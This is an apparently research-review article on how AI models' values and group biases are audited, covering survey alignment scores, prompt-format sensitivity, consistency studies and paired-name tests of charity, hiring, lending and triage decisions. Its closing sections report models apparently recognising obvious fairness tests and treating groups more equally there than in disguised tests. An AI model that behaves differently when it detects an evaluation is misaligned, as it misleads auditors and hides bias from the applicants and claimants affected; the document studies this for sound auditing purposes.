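The ten models differed a good deal in how often they refused and how often they contradicted themselves.

| Model | Refusals and invalid answers | Repeats that differ from the most frequent answer | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.6% | 11.1% | 0.581 |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.2% | 13.4% | 0.591 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.5% | 5.0% | 0.703 |
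| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 6.5% | 0.745 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.5% | 10.8% | 0.699 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 1.2% | 25.5% | 0.608 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.7% | 19.1% | 0.611 |
| Mistral Large | 0.8% | 6.6% | 0.708 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5, high reasoning | 11.2% | 18.5% | 0.584 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5, medium reasoning | 9.5% | 17.7% | 0.581 |

Refusals affect which questions are counted. If any model refused a question all 20 times, the researchers dropped that question for all ten models. This removed eight questions, mostly on controversial topics or specific institutions. One asked how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment, and another asked for a position between left and right. Groups might well differ most on questions like these. Dropping the eight lowered GPT-5.5's overall score from 0.607 to 0.581, a change more than twice the gap between women and men.

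The four models with the highest overall scores are also the four that contradicted themselves least. Steadier models may have more widely shared values, or some of them may consistently choose middling answers. Wightman and colleagues report this habit in Mistral Large and in a Claude Opus model, though they give the latter's version as 4.7 in the main text and 4.6 in the appendix. To see how far the habit could explain the gaps between groups, they scored a hypothetical model that always picks the exact middle. Groups whose members give less extreme answers came out closer to it. This pattern did not match the real models' gaps well enough to explain them fully, but it may account for part of the gap for some groups.

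Using only a model's most frequent answer hides variation between runs and can exaggerate differences in how closely the model matches different respondents. Suppose that a model answers 2 in eleven runs out of twenty and 4 in the other nine. The majority answer is 2, so a respondent who answers 2 scores 1.0 and one who answers 4 scores 0.6. Averaged over all twenty runs, which better reflects what the respondents would encounter in practice, their scores are 0.82 and 0.78. Majority voting therefore increases the gap from 0.04 to 0.40, although there would have been a tie if the model had answered 4 instead of 2 in a single run.

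Wightman and colleagues redrew each model's answers at random from its 20 runs, 200 times, and checked whether the majority answer changed. It changed at least once on four of 45 questions for Claude Opus 4.6 and on 23 for DeepSeek V4. They then resampled the respondents and the models' answers together. This made the 95% interval for DeepSeek V4's overall score about sixty times as wide, going from 0.6079–0.6088 to 0.5936–0.6495. The differences between groups stayed stable, however, which is good evidence that they are not due to chance in which 20 answers the models gave.

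All 20 runs used the same English template, with the options in the survey's own order and a request for a whole number, so they measure only chance variation and not the effect of the prompt. The researchers kept the wording fixed because they needed to compare the models with people who had answered fixed questions. They also cite earlier work that found models fairly consistent on value-laden questions. But experiments by Jung and colleagues and by Nguyen and Ahmad show that reversing a scale or changing the tone can change a model's answers considerably.

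Changing the template could also change the group gaps in a way that resampling did not. For example, if reversing the options makes a model agree with more statements, its answers move closer to those of groups that agree more and further from those of the other groups.

The template is also limited by being in English. A Bulgarian respondent's score is based on a conversation in English, though many Bulgarians would use Bulgarian. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) prompted models from Google and OpenAI in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese to imagine how a set of people would respond on each topic. The models' repeated answers agreed with each other less than repeated samples of human respondents did, and the gap was larger outside English. Better command of a language did not reliably bring a model closer to its speakers' values. The published version,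 which added a third family of models, reaches the same conclusion. English results therefore cannot substitute for results in the other languages of a thirty-country survey.

### Whether people's answers are comparable

So far the human answers have served as the fixed point. Survey researchers do not take this for granted. They test for measurement invariance, which means that a questionnaire measures the same thing in the same way in different groups. It comes in levels:

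- Configural invariance holds if the same questions hang together as measures of the same value in every country.
- Metric invariance holds if, in addition, a given difference in the underlying value shifts people's answers by the same amount everywhere.
- Scalar invariance holds if people who hold a value equally strongly also give the same answer on average, whichever country they live in.

Only scalar invariance justifies comparing averages between countries. *Bringing values back in* (Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz, 2008) tested the European Social Survey's personal-values questions in 20 countries and found configural and metric invariance overall, but scalar invariance only for subsets of countries. According to *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*, those tests could distinguish only seven values because some neighbouring values had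 to be combined. *A Threat to the Occident?* limits its comparison of Muslim immigrants with Christian and non-religious natives to Belgium, Germany, France and Sweden, where the values have the same structure.

Wightman and colleagues cite this research as a reason for confidence in their survey, and it supports the study of relationships, such as whether religious people value tradition more. But the alignment score uses the level of each answer. If people in one country habitually tick half a step further from the model's answer than people elsewhere with the same values, that habit alone lowers their alignment score by 0.083 on the six-point personal-values questions, which is nearly the gap between Sweden and Bulgaria.

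The problem may be less severe than that. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review of such instruments, finds partial scalar invariance for three of the four broad families of values in this questionnaire and considers comparisons valid for those three. The tests also cover only 21 of the 47 questions, so they don't show whether answers to the items on trust, climate and equality are comparable. Comparing rich and poor people in the same country is safer than comparing countries because the respondents at least share a translation, though education may also affect how people use a scale.

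These tests only compare one set of people with another, whereas the alignment score compares people with the model. Durmus and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that surveys designed for humans have limited validity when applied to language models.

### From distance to disadvantage

Wightman and colleagues worry that general-purpose models may "reflect and reinforce the values of already privileged populations". Even if the gaps between model and group values are real, persist when the template changes, and do not come from how people fill in surveys, it is still an open question whether the models disadvantage everyone else.

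A survey comparison can measure how far a model's values are from a group's, but it doesn't show whether that difference harms the group, or harms it more than others. For example, a woman on a low income might ask a chatbot whether to move her elderly mother into her own flat or into a care home, and she might give tradition and family duty more weight than the model's survey answers do. For this difference to harm her, the model's advice would have to reflect the values in its survey answers. The advice would also have to be worse for her by some standard, such as her own goals, and she would have to follow it or lose something by ignoring it. For the harm to be unequal, a richer woman with the same problem would have to fare better.

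Tao and colleagues point out that people's survey answers correlate with what they do, but warn that the same can't be assumed of models. *Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence from more realistic material. It collected 104 real questions that people had put to chatbots, online forums and an advice column, and generated five answers to each. Human participants rated how similar each answer was to their own thoughts, which showed which answers appeal to people who hold which values. Then 44 models rated the answers, using six prompts, three of them with the options reversed. The models gave relatively little weight to tradition, power and achievement, so their low regard for tradition is not confined to abstract questionnaires. But rating someone else's advice on a six-point scale is different from giving advice, and Jung and colleagues found that better scores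 on bias tests went with worse reference letters, which is a reason not to infer from these ratings what advice the models would give.

Agreement between a model's values and a group's values is also a poor measure of how well the model serves that group. A user may disagree with the model about adoption by gay couples and still get an excellent answer about care homes or overtime pay. A more direct test would compare models and check whether those with larger income gaps on the survey also give poorer users worse advice. If so, auditors could use the cheap survey as an early warning. None of these survey studies made that comparison.

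Some would argue that unequal representation is a harm in itself, whatever its consequences. But much of the literature that seems to take this view in fact predicts consequences. Durmus and colleagues fear that models will promote dominant worldviews and make people's beliefs more alike. Tao and colleagues suggest that people who write emails with a model's help may unintentionally express more trust in others, or more support for gender equality, than they feel, and so misrepresent themselves to coworkers. These effects are plausible, and researchers can look for them.

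The argument about standing does not depend on consequences. Hundreds of millions of people consult a handful of models, and if those models treat the outlook of educated Swedes as the neutral default, a Bulgarian labourer has to explain his own outlook before he gets an answer that starts from it. He may reasonably object to that even if the answer is good.

Turning this objection into a standard raises serious difficulties. Santurkar and colleagues note that matching a group's views is not always desirable, since some groups hold racist views, and not always possible, since no model can agree with both Democrats and Republicans on abortion. They offer their measure as a probe and warn developers against optimising it. If the models differ from more religious respondents because they support equal rights more, closing the gap would require the models to support equal rights less. Expressing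 no values would not achieve equality either. The imaginary model that always chose the middle answer had no values to impose, but it still scored unequally across groups.

Prompting a model to represent a particular country can introduce new harms. When Durmus and colleagues asked their model to answer as a Russian would, it assigned a 74% probability to the answer that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, a view that about 31% of Russians hold. In the study by Tao and colleagues, telling GPT-4o which country to represent cut its distance from Jordan's values from 4.10 to 0.36 but raised its distance from Finland's from 0.20 to 2.43. A developer who used such prompts to correct for group membership would give some users an exaggerated picture of the people around them.

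Equal closeness is therefore a bad general requirement, and a gap in alignment scores is better reported as a finding than as a violation. But when someone uses a model to stand in for people, misrepresenting them is itself an error, and an auditor can measure it for each group against people's actual answers. *Implicit bias in digital health* found that models reproduce the public's attitudes to health more accurately for internet users and for people with more education and income. A health agency that consulted such a model instead of running a survey would learn least about the people who may most need its help.

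## Rewording experiments on how far value scores move

An experimenter can test how much a survey result depends on its template by changing the prompt format, keeping the meaning of the questions fixed, and measuring how far the answers move. Some movement is inevitable, so the conclusion depends on what the experimenter compares the movement with.

In 2024, Sclar and colleagues published a study of models' sensitivity to prompt formatting. Nguyen and Ahmad note that this problem is not limited to questions about values. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, published the same year, Röttger and colleagues studied values and opinions. According to Khan and colleagues, Röttger and colleagues found that small changes in phrasing could move answers by more than the differences between the preferences under study.

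### Shifts larger than the gap between countries

In their own survey experiment, Khan and colleagues used 180 questions with four ordered options and human answers from 15 countries. They varied the order of the options and whether the model had to give an option's number or its full text. They asked each question three times, at the setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's replies. Both changes significantly altered the answers of all five models, and the average shift was often larger than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries. Two auditors whose surveys differed only in the order of the options could therefore disagree about a model by more than a typical country differs from the average.

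The hiring test used 100 pairs of the rewritten cover letters for each of six cultural dimensions. The researchers changed four features of the judging task and checked whether the models' preference between the two tones changed.

| Change to the judging task | Dimensions with a significant shift, out of six |
|---|---|
| Comparing two letters or rating each alone | 3 |
| Four, five or six points on the scale | 5 |
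| Model addressed as hiring manager, job applicant or career coach | 3 |
| Giving reasons before the rating or giving none | 3 |

No dimension was stable under all four changes. Power distance, the acceptance of hierarchy, was the most stable and shifted only when the length of the scale changed. Some of the changes are not trivial, since a career coach might reasonably look for different things in a letter than a hiring manager does, and a model that has to give reasons may judge more carefully.

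The p-values behind this table are easier to trust than the effect sizes published with them. For two conditions, the effect size is |w₁μ₁ − w₂μ₂|, where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average ratings and w₁ and w₂ are each condition's share of all ratings. If both averages are 0.4 but one condition has three quarters of the ratings, the formula gives 0.2 even though the averages do not differ. If the shares are equal, it gives half the difference between the averages. The significance test kept the group sizes fixed, so it does not have this problem.

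Khan and colleagues also tested extrapolation, the assumption that a model's agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts its agreement on others. They had the models answer a 24-question survey as residents of 65 countries, grouped the countries by their scores, and compared groupings based on some of the six dimensions with the grouping based on all six. With only a few dimensions, the match was close to chance. Human survey data gave much the same result, so the failure is not unique to models. The researchers also assigned each country to only one of the five models, which makes it hard to separate differences between countries from differences between models. Even so, an audit of a model's views on religion is poor evidence about its views on hierarchy.

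Steering, or prompting a model to answer as a typical person from a given country, failed more clearly. Across 15 countries, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from the human answers as the countries' answers were from each other. Using software to optimise the prompt on half of the questions reduced the ratio to 1.94. Some of this distance would probably remain even if a model imitated one person perfectly, because an individual Nigerian may also be far from the Nigerian average. Even so, an auditor can't use a model's imitation of a Nigerian in place of Nigerian respondents.

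Khan and colleagues re-ran an earlier study of how models choose between saving lives in different countries, and found that GPT-4o ranked nationalities only when it had no neutral option. In the original study, *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues forced models to choose between two outcomes and reported that GPT-4o valued American lives below Chinese lives, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. Khan and colleagues compared 11 countries in every pairing and in both orders. They averaged ratings, whereas the original study calculated exchange rates between lives from fitted curves, so the re-run does not refute the original figures.

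Whether the ranking is an artefact of the missing neutral option depends on how someone uses the model. An employer choosing between two good applicants for one interview slot has no neutral option either, so a slight leaning that never appears when the model can answer "No preference" could decide who gets the interview. The audit should offer a neutral option only if the deployed system has one.

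### The noise-to-signal ratio

In August 2026, Nguyen and Ahmad proposed a single number for judging whether a survey answer is stable enough to interpret. They put their ten questions to twelve models under 30 versions of the instructions. These combined three tones with ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "an average person" or "a world citizen". One of the combative versions told the model to "be bold". To measure chance variation, they also ran one neutral version ten times with different seeds, the numbers that start a model's random draws. For each model and question, they then calculated:

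noise-to-signal ratio = (seed spread + prompt spread) / between-model spread

Each spread is a standard deviation, and the between-model spread is that of the models' average answers to the question. A ratio above 1 means that one run of the survey cannot reliably distinguish the model from the panel average.

When Mistral-7B, a small French model, rated the importance of God in one's life from 1 to 10, its answers had a standard deviation of 2.26 across seeds and 3.74 across prompts. The spread between models was 1.90, so the ratio of within-model to between-model variation was (2.26 + 3.74) / 1.90, or 3.16. The standard deviation across prompts was not far from the maximum of 4.5, which a model would reach by answering 1 half the time and 10 the other half. Only 18 of the 30 prompt versions produced a usable answer.

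Refusals removed three of the 120 combinations of model and question. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of the remaining 117 (42%) and above 2 in 14. On the map of world values, a change of tone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 units and Qwen2.5-3B, a small Chinese model, by no more than 0.11. On average, both the friendly and the combative tone moved models towards self-expression and secular values. Averaging over more prompts in the same tone would not remove this shift.

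Some of the instability came from the researchers' own rewording. They first asked about "the role of God" because one model refused the survey's wording, and the median ratio for that question was 1.45, the worst of the ten. The ratio fell to 0.95 when they restored "How important is God in your life?" The two phrases also differ slightly in meaning, which shows how hard it is to be sure that a rewording is harmless.

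One weakness of the ratio as a test is that it adds the two spreads, which gives an upper limit on the noise. If seeds and prompts act independently, the combined spread for Mistral-7B is √(2.26² + 3.74²), or 4.37, and the ratio falls to 2.30. Overstating the noise makes it easier for an answer to fail, although Nguyen and Ahmad call adding the spreads conservative.

A model with a low ratio can also be unstable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a ratio of only 0.57 on whether homosexuality is justifiable, but it gave a different answer from its reference answer under 25 of the 29 other prompts. Most of these changes must have been small, since the spread was 1.23 points on a ten-point scale. The ratio was low mainly because the models disagreed widely with one another on this question.

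That dependence on other models is the most serious problem for an audit. If a researcher adds two models with unusual views about God, the ratio for Mistral-7B falls, although its answers are no steadier. If all the models agreed, the between-model spread would be close to zero, and even a very steady model could fail. For the employer's audit, the relevant signal is the gap between religious and other applicants, and the noise is how much that gap changes from one format to another. A prompt that raises every applicant's score by a point would worsen the noise-to-signal ratio without changing the gap.

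The choice of models also limits the results. Nine of the twelve are far smaller than the leading commercial systems, with eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set by training) or fewer. Their ratios were above 1 in 40 of 87 cases, compared with 9 of 30 for the three commercial models. The commercial figure is probably too low, because the researchers could not fully control the random draws, and Claude's seed spread is zero by construction. Size does not fully explain the results, since GPT-4o failed on six of its ten questions, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B failed on none and always gave the same answer to seven. That consistency may reflect firm views or just a tendency to pick certain numbers, and the ratio cannot distinguish the two.

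### Evidence for stable values

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) make the most careful case for consistency in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*. They used about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. GPT-4 wrote the questions and the rewordings, and two of the researchers checked the English ones by hand. They measured whether a model kept the same stance, for example for or against euthanasia, when they reworded a question, translated it, replaced it with a related one or asked for an open-ended answer.

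The inconsistency score is 0 when a model's answers are identical and about 0.46 when it switches completely between support and opposition. On related questions about American topics, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 averaged 0.19, while 84 human participants averaged 0.29. Models with at least 34 billion parameters were generally about as consistent as people or more so. Llama 3's scores varied widely by topic, with about 0.4 on euthanasia and 0 on women's rights.

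The comparison with people favours the models, because Moore and colleagues scored models on the probability they gave each answer but scored people only on the answer they chose. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 51% under one wording and 49% under another, its inconsistency score is almost zero, even though its most likely answer has changed. An equally undecided person who says "yes" and then "no" gets the maximum inconsistency score.

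This may also explain why base models were generally more consistent than the assistants built from them. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that base models split their answers almost evenly, and a model that always split them exactly evenly would appear perfectly consistent without favouring any view.

In *Do LLMs Have Values?* (September 2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues gave 106 models 242 items from the World Values Survey, each in 625 imagined situations. They converted the answers into scores for ten basic values, such as power, tradition and benevolence, and compared them with scores for about 95,000 human respondents. They conclude that advanced models have a concentrated core of values that matches no human population.

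Zhang and colleagues' figures do not show that advanced models are steadier. The average spread of a model's scores around its own centre is 0.159 for closed commercial models and 0.110 for open ones, so the commercial models are less steady on average. Of the 22 models listed individually, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 have the widest spreads, at 0.453 and 0.480. They respond that the open models are scattered over different positions, while the commercial models share one. Nine of the twelve listed commercial models are closest to the same human profile, compared with one of the ten open models. But six of those nine come from OpenAI, and the commercial models' distances from the average person cover a wider range than the open models' do.

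The 625 situations also differ in substance, varying economic hardship, social norms, risk to the community and the respondent's place in a hierarchy. A sensible person might answer differently in poverty than in comfort, so the study measures sensitivity to circumstances rather than to wording. Scores for power, stimulation and hedonism moved most, while those for universalism and benevolence moved little.

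Pooling 242 items into ten scores also hides changes in individual answers. If 40 items contribute to a score and each varies independently by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, their average varies by only about 0.05. A score also may not measure the intended value. Five language models voted on which values each item expresses, and all five assigned the item on the importance of friends to both stimulation and conformity, which are opposed in the underlying theory.

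### Why the studies disagree

| Study | What changed | Form of the answer | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, survey test | Option order; number or text reply | Four-point scale | Differences between countries |
| Nguyen and Ahmad | Tone; description of the respondent | Survey scales of up to ten points | Differences between models |
| Moore and colleagues, rewording test | Wording of the question | For, against or sometimes neutral | People's own inconsistency |
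| Zhang and colleagues | The imagined situation | Ten scores pooled from 242 items | Variation among people |

The choice of models explains only part of the disagreement, because all four studies tested GPT-4o. Moore and colleagues include it in their finding that models are relatively consistent, but its results shifted with the format in Khan and colleagues' tests, and it had a ratio above 1 on most of Nguyen and Ahmad's questions. The small models in Nguyen and Ahmad's study probably inflate the overall failure rate, but they cannot explain GPT-4o's results.

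Consistency also varies with the topic. Llama 3 was more than twice as consistent on uncontroversial topics, such as national parks, as on controversial ones, though for GPT-4o the difference was only about 17%. Of the ten survey questions, the one on abortion had the highest median noise-to-signal ratio. Easy questions do not explain the models' favourable comparison with people, because the human participants answered only about controversial topics.

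The results conflict mostly because the studies measure change differently. If a model's answer moves from 8 to 6 on a ten-point scale of support, the score drops by two points, but a test of stance would record no change because both answers are in favour. The studies also altered different parts of the prompt. A model may answer consistently when a question is reworded but change its answer when the options are reordered, because it tends to choose the first one.

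The studies differ even more in what they compare models with. Moore and colleagues use the consistency of individual people, while Khan and colleagues use the differences between national averages. People often contradict themselves, but averaging over many people cancels out much of this inconsistency, so the differences between countries are small compared with the inconsistency of one person. Both studies can therefore be right, because a model can be as consistent as a person while its value scores still shift by more than the gap between countries.

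Human-level consistency is too low a standard for auditing a model, because an employer who runs one model with one prompt applies the same quirks to every applicant. If a hundred hiring managers each have their own quirks, an applicant whom one rejects may do better with another.

### Multiple-choice and open-ended answers

People who ask a chatbot for advice seldom give it numbered options, so results from a multiple-choice survey need to hold for open-ended answers too. Moore and colleagues found that they mostly did. Models were generally somewhat less consistent in open-ended answers than in multiple choice, and for one Japanese-language model the difference on related questions was 57%. Llama 2, however, was about 20% less consistent in multiple choice.

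In a later study, *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) found larger differences. They wrote 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right, sometimes during a natural disaster or civil unrest. The models either rated their support from 1 to 5 or wrote a paragraph, which GPT-4.1 scored on the same scale. The two methods agreed well for some models, such as Qwen 2.5 72B, but not for others, such as Llama 3.3 70B.

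The researchers also compared the models with four people on 20 of the scenarios. None of the eleven models differed significantly from the people on the rating scale, but nine did in their paragraphs, and most of those nine supported restrictions more than the people did. With so few people and scenarios, the lack of significant differences on the rating scale is weak evidence of agreement. The paragraph scores are also imprecise. Two human evaluators gave the same score to only 56% of a sample, though their scores were within one point of each other 95% of the time. Even so, an auditor who used only the rating scale would not have known that the paragraphs might differ.

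Answers also varied by language. Most models supported restrictions more in Chinese and Hindi than in English, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's average was 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. Moore and colleagues had found fair consistency across translations, but they did not test Hindi or Spanish. Language often correlates with national origin, so a difference between Spanish and Hindi answers may itself be a group effect, and an auditor should not average it away.

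The way a model arrives at a number can matter as much as the question. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) compared four small models with human survey data. He asked for either a number alone or reasoning first, and used either the single reply built from the most probable words or a set of randomly drawn replies. His main measure is the average squared difference from a country's mean answers on a scale from 0 to 1. Between human populations, this measure ranges from 0.009 for the United States and Britain to 0.069 for Germany and Iran.

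With reasoning, a Mistral model was 0.022 from the American average when its words were drawn at random, about as close as some Western countries are to each other. When it used the most probable words instead, it was 0.188 away, much farther than Germany is from Iran. With random draws, reasoning improved the match for three of the models but increased the distance for EuroLLM, a model for European languages, from 0.059 to 0.125.

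Libovický also checked whether a model's answers correlate with one another as people's do. For example, people who want a larger role for religion may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. The Mistral set-up that came closest to the American averages reproduced such patterns badly. Its distance from the American pattern was 1.62, whereas the distances between human populations ranged from 0.64 to 0.95. A model can therefore match a country's average answers while combining opinions in ways its people do not.

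Having models rank values against each other keeps them from rating everything as important, but the wording of the prompt still affects the results. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, 2026), twelve models ranked 140 moral statements ten times at each of two randomness settings. Some models gave almost the same ranking every time and others did not, and rephrasing the prompt added noticeable variation. Models with stable rankings did not necessarily have priorities similar to those of the 35 people who sorted the same statements.

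### Stated values and behaviour

A model's survey answers may be a poor guide to its behaviour. According to Samway and colleagues, a 2025 study by Shen and colleagues compared three ways of measuring a model's values: the probabilities of the answer options, the probabilities of whole sequences of text, and open-ended replies. Small changes to the input changed the results of all three, and the measured values correlated only weakly with the model's behaviour in situations that involved values. Zheng and colleagues also cite research on a "value–action gap" and present their rankings as a description of priorities, which may not carry over to behaviour.

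Unstable measurement could be part of the reason. A standard formula in psychology describes how noise weakens a correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

Reliability runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (no noise). If the true correlation between a model's stated values and its behaviour is 0.6, and both measures have a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation will be about 0.3. Averaging the survey scores over many prompt formats would make them more reliable and might reveal a stronger correlation.

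Noise probably doesn't explain everything, though. The self-descriptions that Contreras collected were very consistent but still predicted the models' writing poorly. Noise also doesn't easily explain the reversal that Jung and colleagues found between bias-test scores and behaviour, because it pulls a correlation towards zero without systematically reversing it. An auditor of the employer's cover-letter tool can still use a questionnaire to decide which differences in tone to test first.

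## Paired prompts that change only the person

An auditor who doubts what a questionnaire reveals about a model's decisions can test the decisions directly. The auditor sends the model two copies of a cover letter that differ only in a sign of the applicant's group, usually the name. If the scores for these paired prompts differ consistently, and the auditor has ruled out chance and the effect of making any edit at all, then the model is responding to the applicant's apparent group.

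### From résumés to prompts

The method comes from field experiments on employers. In the best-known one, published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job ads with invented résumés and varied the names. Résumés with White-sounding names, such as Emily or Greg, brought more calls from employers than equivalent résumés with Black-sounding names, such as Lakisha or Jamal. An auditor can reuse the same text under many names because a language model can judge each request without seeing the others, whereas an employer would notice the repetition.

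Tests of language models have found bias both for and against disadvantaged groups. In 2023 Tamkin and colleagues gave Claude 2.0 70 important decisions about people, and it favoured women and ethnic minorities. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) lists eight earlier studies of this type. Two found that models favoured disadvantaged groups, four found that models penalised them, and two found that the direction varied. Even the same models can produce both results. Nghiem and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 favoured female names when choosing from a set of candidates, but suggested lower salaries for women when considering one candidate at a time. Most of these studies differed in their models, names, materials and tasks at once, so comparing them cannot show which difference reversed the result.

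### Requests for charitable aid

Lukk tested fourteen models on three tasks using the same 75 appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education. The appeals were modelled on real campaigns from the fundraising site GoFundMe, and each appeared under names that signalled White, Black, Hispanic or Asian men and women. The models rated single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked several appeals side by side, and divided $10,000 among several claimants.

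| Compared with White claimants | Rated alone (points) | Ranked together (positions) |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.09 | No effect |
| Hispanic | +0.06 | −0.044 (interval includes zero) |
| Asian | +0.05 | −0.067 |

Only Asian claimants clearly went from an advantage in ratings to a disadvantage in rankings. The disadvantage was small, equivalent to dropping one place in one of every 15 rankings. The models rated appeals one at a time but ranked them together, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of ranking from the effect of seeing the other claimants.

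Models divided money more equally when the test was obvious. When the appeals in a prompt differed only in the names, the median model always gave everyone the same amount. Grok 4.20 was the clearest exception, dividing the money equally in only about a third of the prompts that varied race. Lukk then disguised the test by giving each claimant a different story and rotating the names, so that over many prompts each story was paired with every group equally often. With the test disguised, the median model split the money equally in only 2% of the prompts that varied race. The average gap between White claimants and the other groups rose from $36 to $121, and the gap between women and men rose from $25 to $102.

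Lukk concludes that tests with identical appeals understate bias, perhaps because models recognise them as tests. The dollar figures are weaker evidence for this than they look, because they average the size of each model's gap and ignore its direction, so chance variation inflates them instead of cancelling out. If an unbiased model's measured gap varies by chance with a standard deviation of $100, its average size will be about $80. Equal splitting removes this variation from the obvious tests, while the different stories add some to the disguised ones. Part of the rise from $36 to $121 would therefore appear even if no model favoured any group.

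The cause of a claimant's need mattered far more than the name. Claimants whose problem had an outside cause, such as a layoff, received $469 more on average than those who had made a bad choice, who in turn received $691 more than those with a stigmatised problem such as drinking. Among claimants with a stigmatised problem, those who said they were dealing with it received $795 more than those who did not. The models thus applied a value judgement about blame consistently across all three tasks.

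### Hiring, lending and medical triage

In September 2026, Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the reversal also occurs in decisions that regulators watch (*The Audit Decides the Verdict*). They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They took twelve public profiles for each of hiring, lending and emergency triage, and presented every profile under the forty names from the charity study. The models rated a profile from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision about it, or ranked four profiles with ties allowed.

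Vohra and Ravikiran did not find the reversal. They compared Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with White applicants, and women with men, in three domains and three formats, for 36 comparisons in total. About two of these would reach p < 0.05 by chance even if there were no real differences, so the researchers used a stricter threshold that corrects for the number of tests, and none of the comparisons met it.

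The main test, fixed before data collection, measured how much the gap between groups changed with the format (a format-by-group interaction). The gap between Black and White job applicants differed by only 0.01 standard deviations between rating and ranking. But the 95% interval ran from −0.15 to 0.17, so the result doesn't rule out a reversal as small as the one in the charity study.

Vohra and Ravikiran therefore rely more on equivalence bounds, which show whether the data rule out a gap as large as a margin set beforehand. Their margins were the largest racial gaps Lukk had found, 0.090 points for rating and 0.067 positions for ranking. In the table, positive numbers favour Black applicants.

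| Task and domain | Gap between Black and White applicants (95% interval) | Gap as large as the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Rating, hiring | +0.047 points (0.002 to 0.092) | Excluded |
| Rating, lending | +0.045 points (0.016 to 0.074) | Excluded |
| Rating, triage | +0.003 points (−0.015 to 0.021) | Excluded |
| Ranking, hiring | +0.008 positions (−0.044 to 0.060) | Excluded |
| Ranking, lending | Not significant | Not excluded |
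| Ranking, triage | Not significant | Not excluded |

The hiring ratings only just pass the equivalence test, because it uses the narrower 90% interval, which ends at 0.084. After seeing that their first estimate for hiring rankings was too imprecise, the researchers added 12,000 ranked applications, which let them bound the gap at 0.052 positions. This bound is for Black applicants, so it does not rule out that Asian job applicants face the same penalty that Asian claimants did in the charity rankings.

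The rankings in lending and triage are inconclusive because the audit could not reliably detect gaps as small as the margin. Its detection floor is the smallest gap it had an 80% chance of finding. The floor was 0.132 positions in lending, about twice the margin, and 0.232 in triage, about three and a half times the margin.

To check whether their analysis could detect bias, Vohra and Ravikiran planted gaps in the triage rankings. The analysis estimated a gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. It estimated gaps of 0.10 and 0.05 as 0.08 and 0.03, but the uncertainty ranges for both estimates included zero. The analysis can therefore detect larger gaps but is less reliable for gaps of the size in dispute.

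Vohra and Ravikiran also gave the original charity appeals to their own five models. Both gaps had the same direction as before, but neither was clearly different from zero. The reversal may depend on something in the charity appeals, or on forcing models to rank claimants in strict order, which their study did not do. An auditor whose client needs a strict shortlist should therefore have the models produce one during the audit.

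No result remained significant after correction, but this does not show that the models treated everyone alike. The rating gap in lending is three times its standard error, giving a p-value of about 0.003, whereas a single result among 36 needs a p-value of about 0.0014 or lower to pass the corrected threshold. The ratings in hiring and lending slightly favour Black applicants, as in the charity study. The hiring gap of 0.047 points amounts to one extra point for one applicant in 21. It did not carry over to the yes-or-no decisions, where the shares of Black and White applicants shortlisted differed by 0.2 percentage points. With an average of 56% shortlisted, the impact ratio is above 0.99.

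A November 2026 audit of pain treatment had a similar outcome. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested 17 models in 24 configurations on medical cases that differed only in the patient's race and sex. None of 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction across the study. Six remained significant under a weaker correction within a single model, and in all six a Black patient received a higher pain rating or more opioids than a White man with the same symptoms. The choice of model mattered much more. For the same White male patients, one configuration recommended the high opioid dose in 6% of answers and another in 93%.

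This audit also shows how a task can hide a bias. In a pilot, Young and Matthews included the patient's own pain rating in the case, and two of the four models copied that number in every answer, so it was the same for every group. In the main study, nine of the 17 configurations run on the larger set of cases offered the White men an opioid at least 95% of the time, which left almost no room for any other group to be offered one more often.

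### Recognised tests and the order of candidates

The charity study did not explain why models treat identical appeals equally. To find out, Vohra and Ravikiran created groups of four applications that were identical except for a hobby or a neighbourhood. The models gave all four applicants the same rank every time, as they did when only the race differed. Identical content is therefore enough to produce a tie, so ties are not evidence that a model handles race with special care.

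This is hard to separate from test recognition, because identical applications also look like a test. In a new session, the researchers showed each model its earlier request and asked about its purpose. When "a test of fairness or demographic bias" was one of five options, the models chose it for 100% of the obvious race tests. But they also chose it for 74% of disguised control prompts in which race did not vary, so the option seems to have suggested the answer. Asked to describe the purpose in their own words, the models identified 89% of the obvious race tests and only 2% of the disguised ones. They also described 89% of the hobby and neighbourhood prompts as fairness tests.

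An auditor learns little about how a model ranks candidates by giving it identical applications. Prompts that disguise the test are more informative, though what a model says about a request is only indirect evidence of whether it recognised the request as a test while answering.

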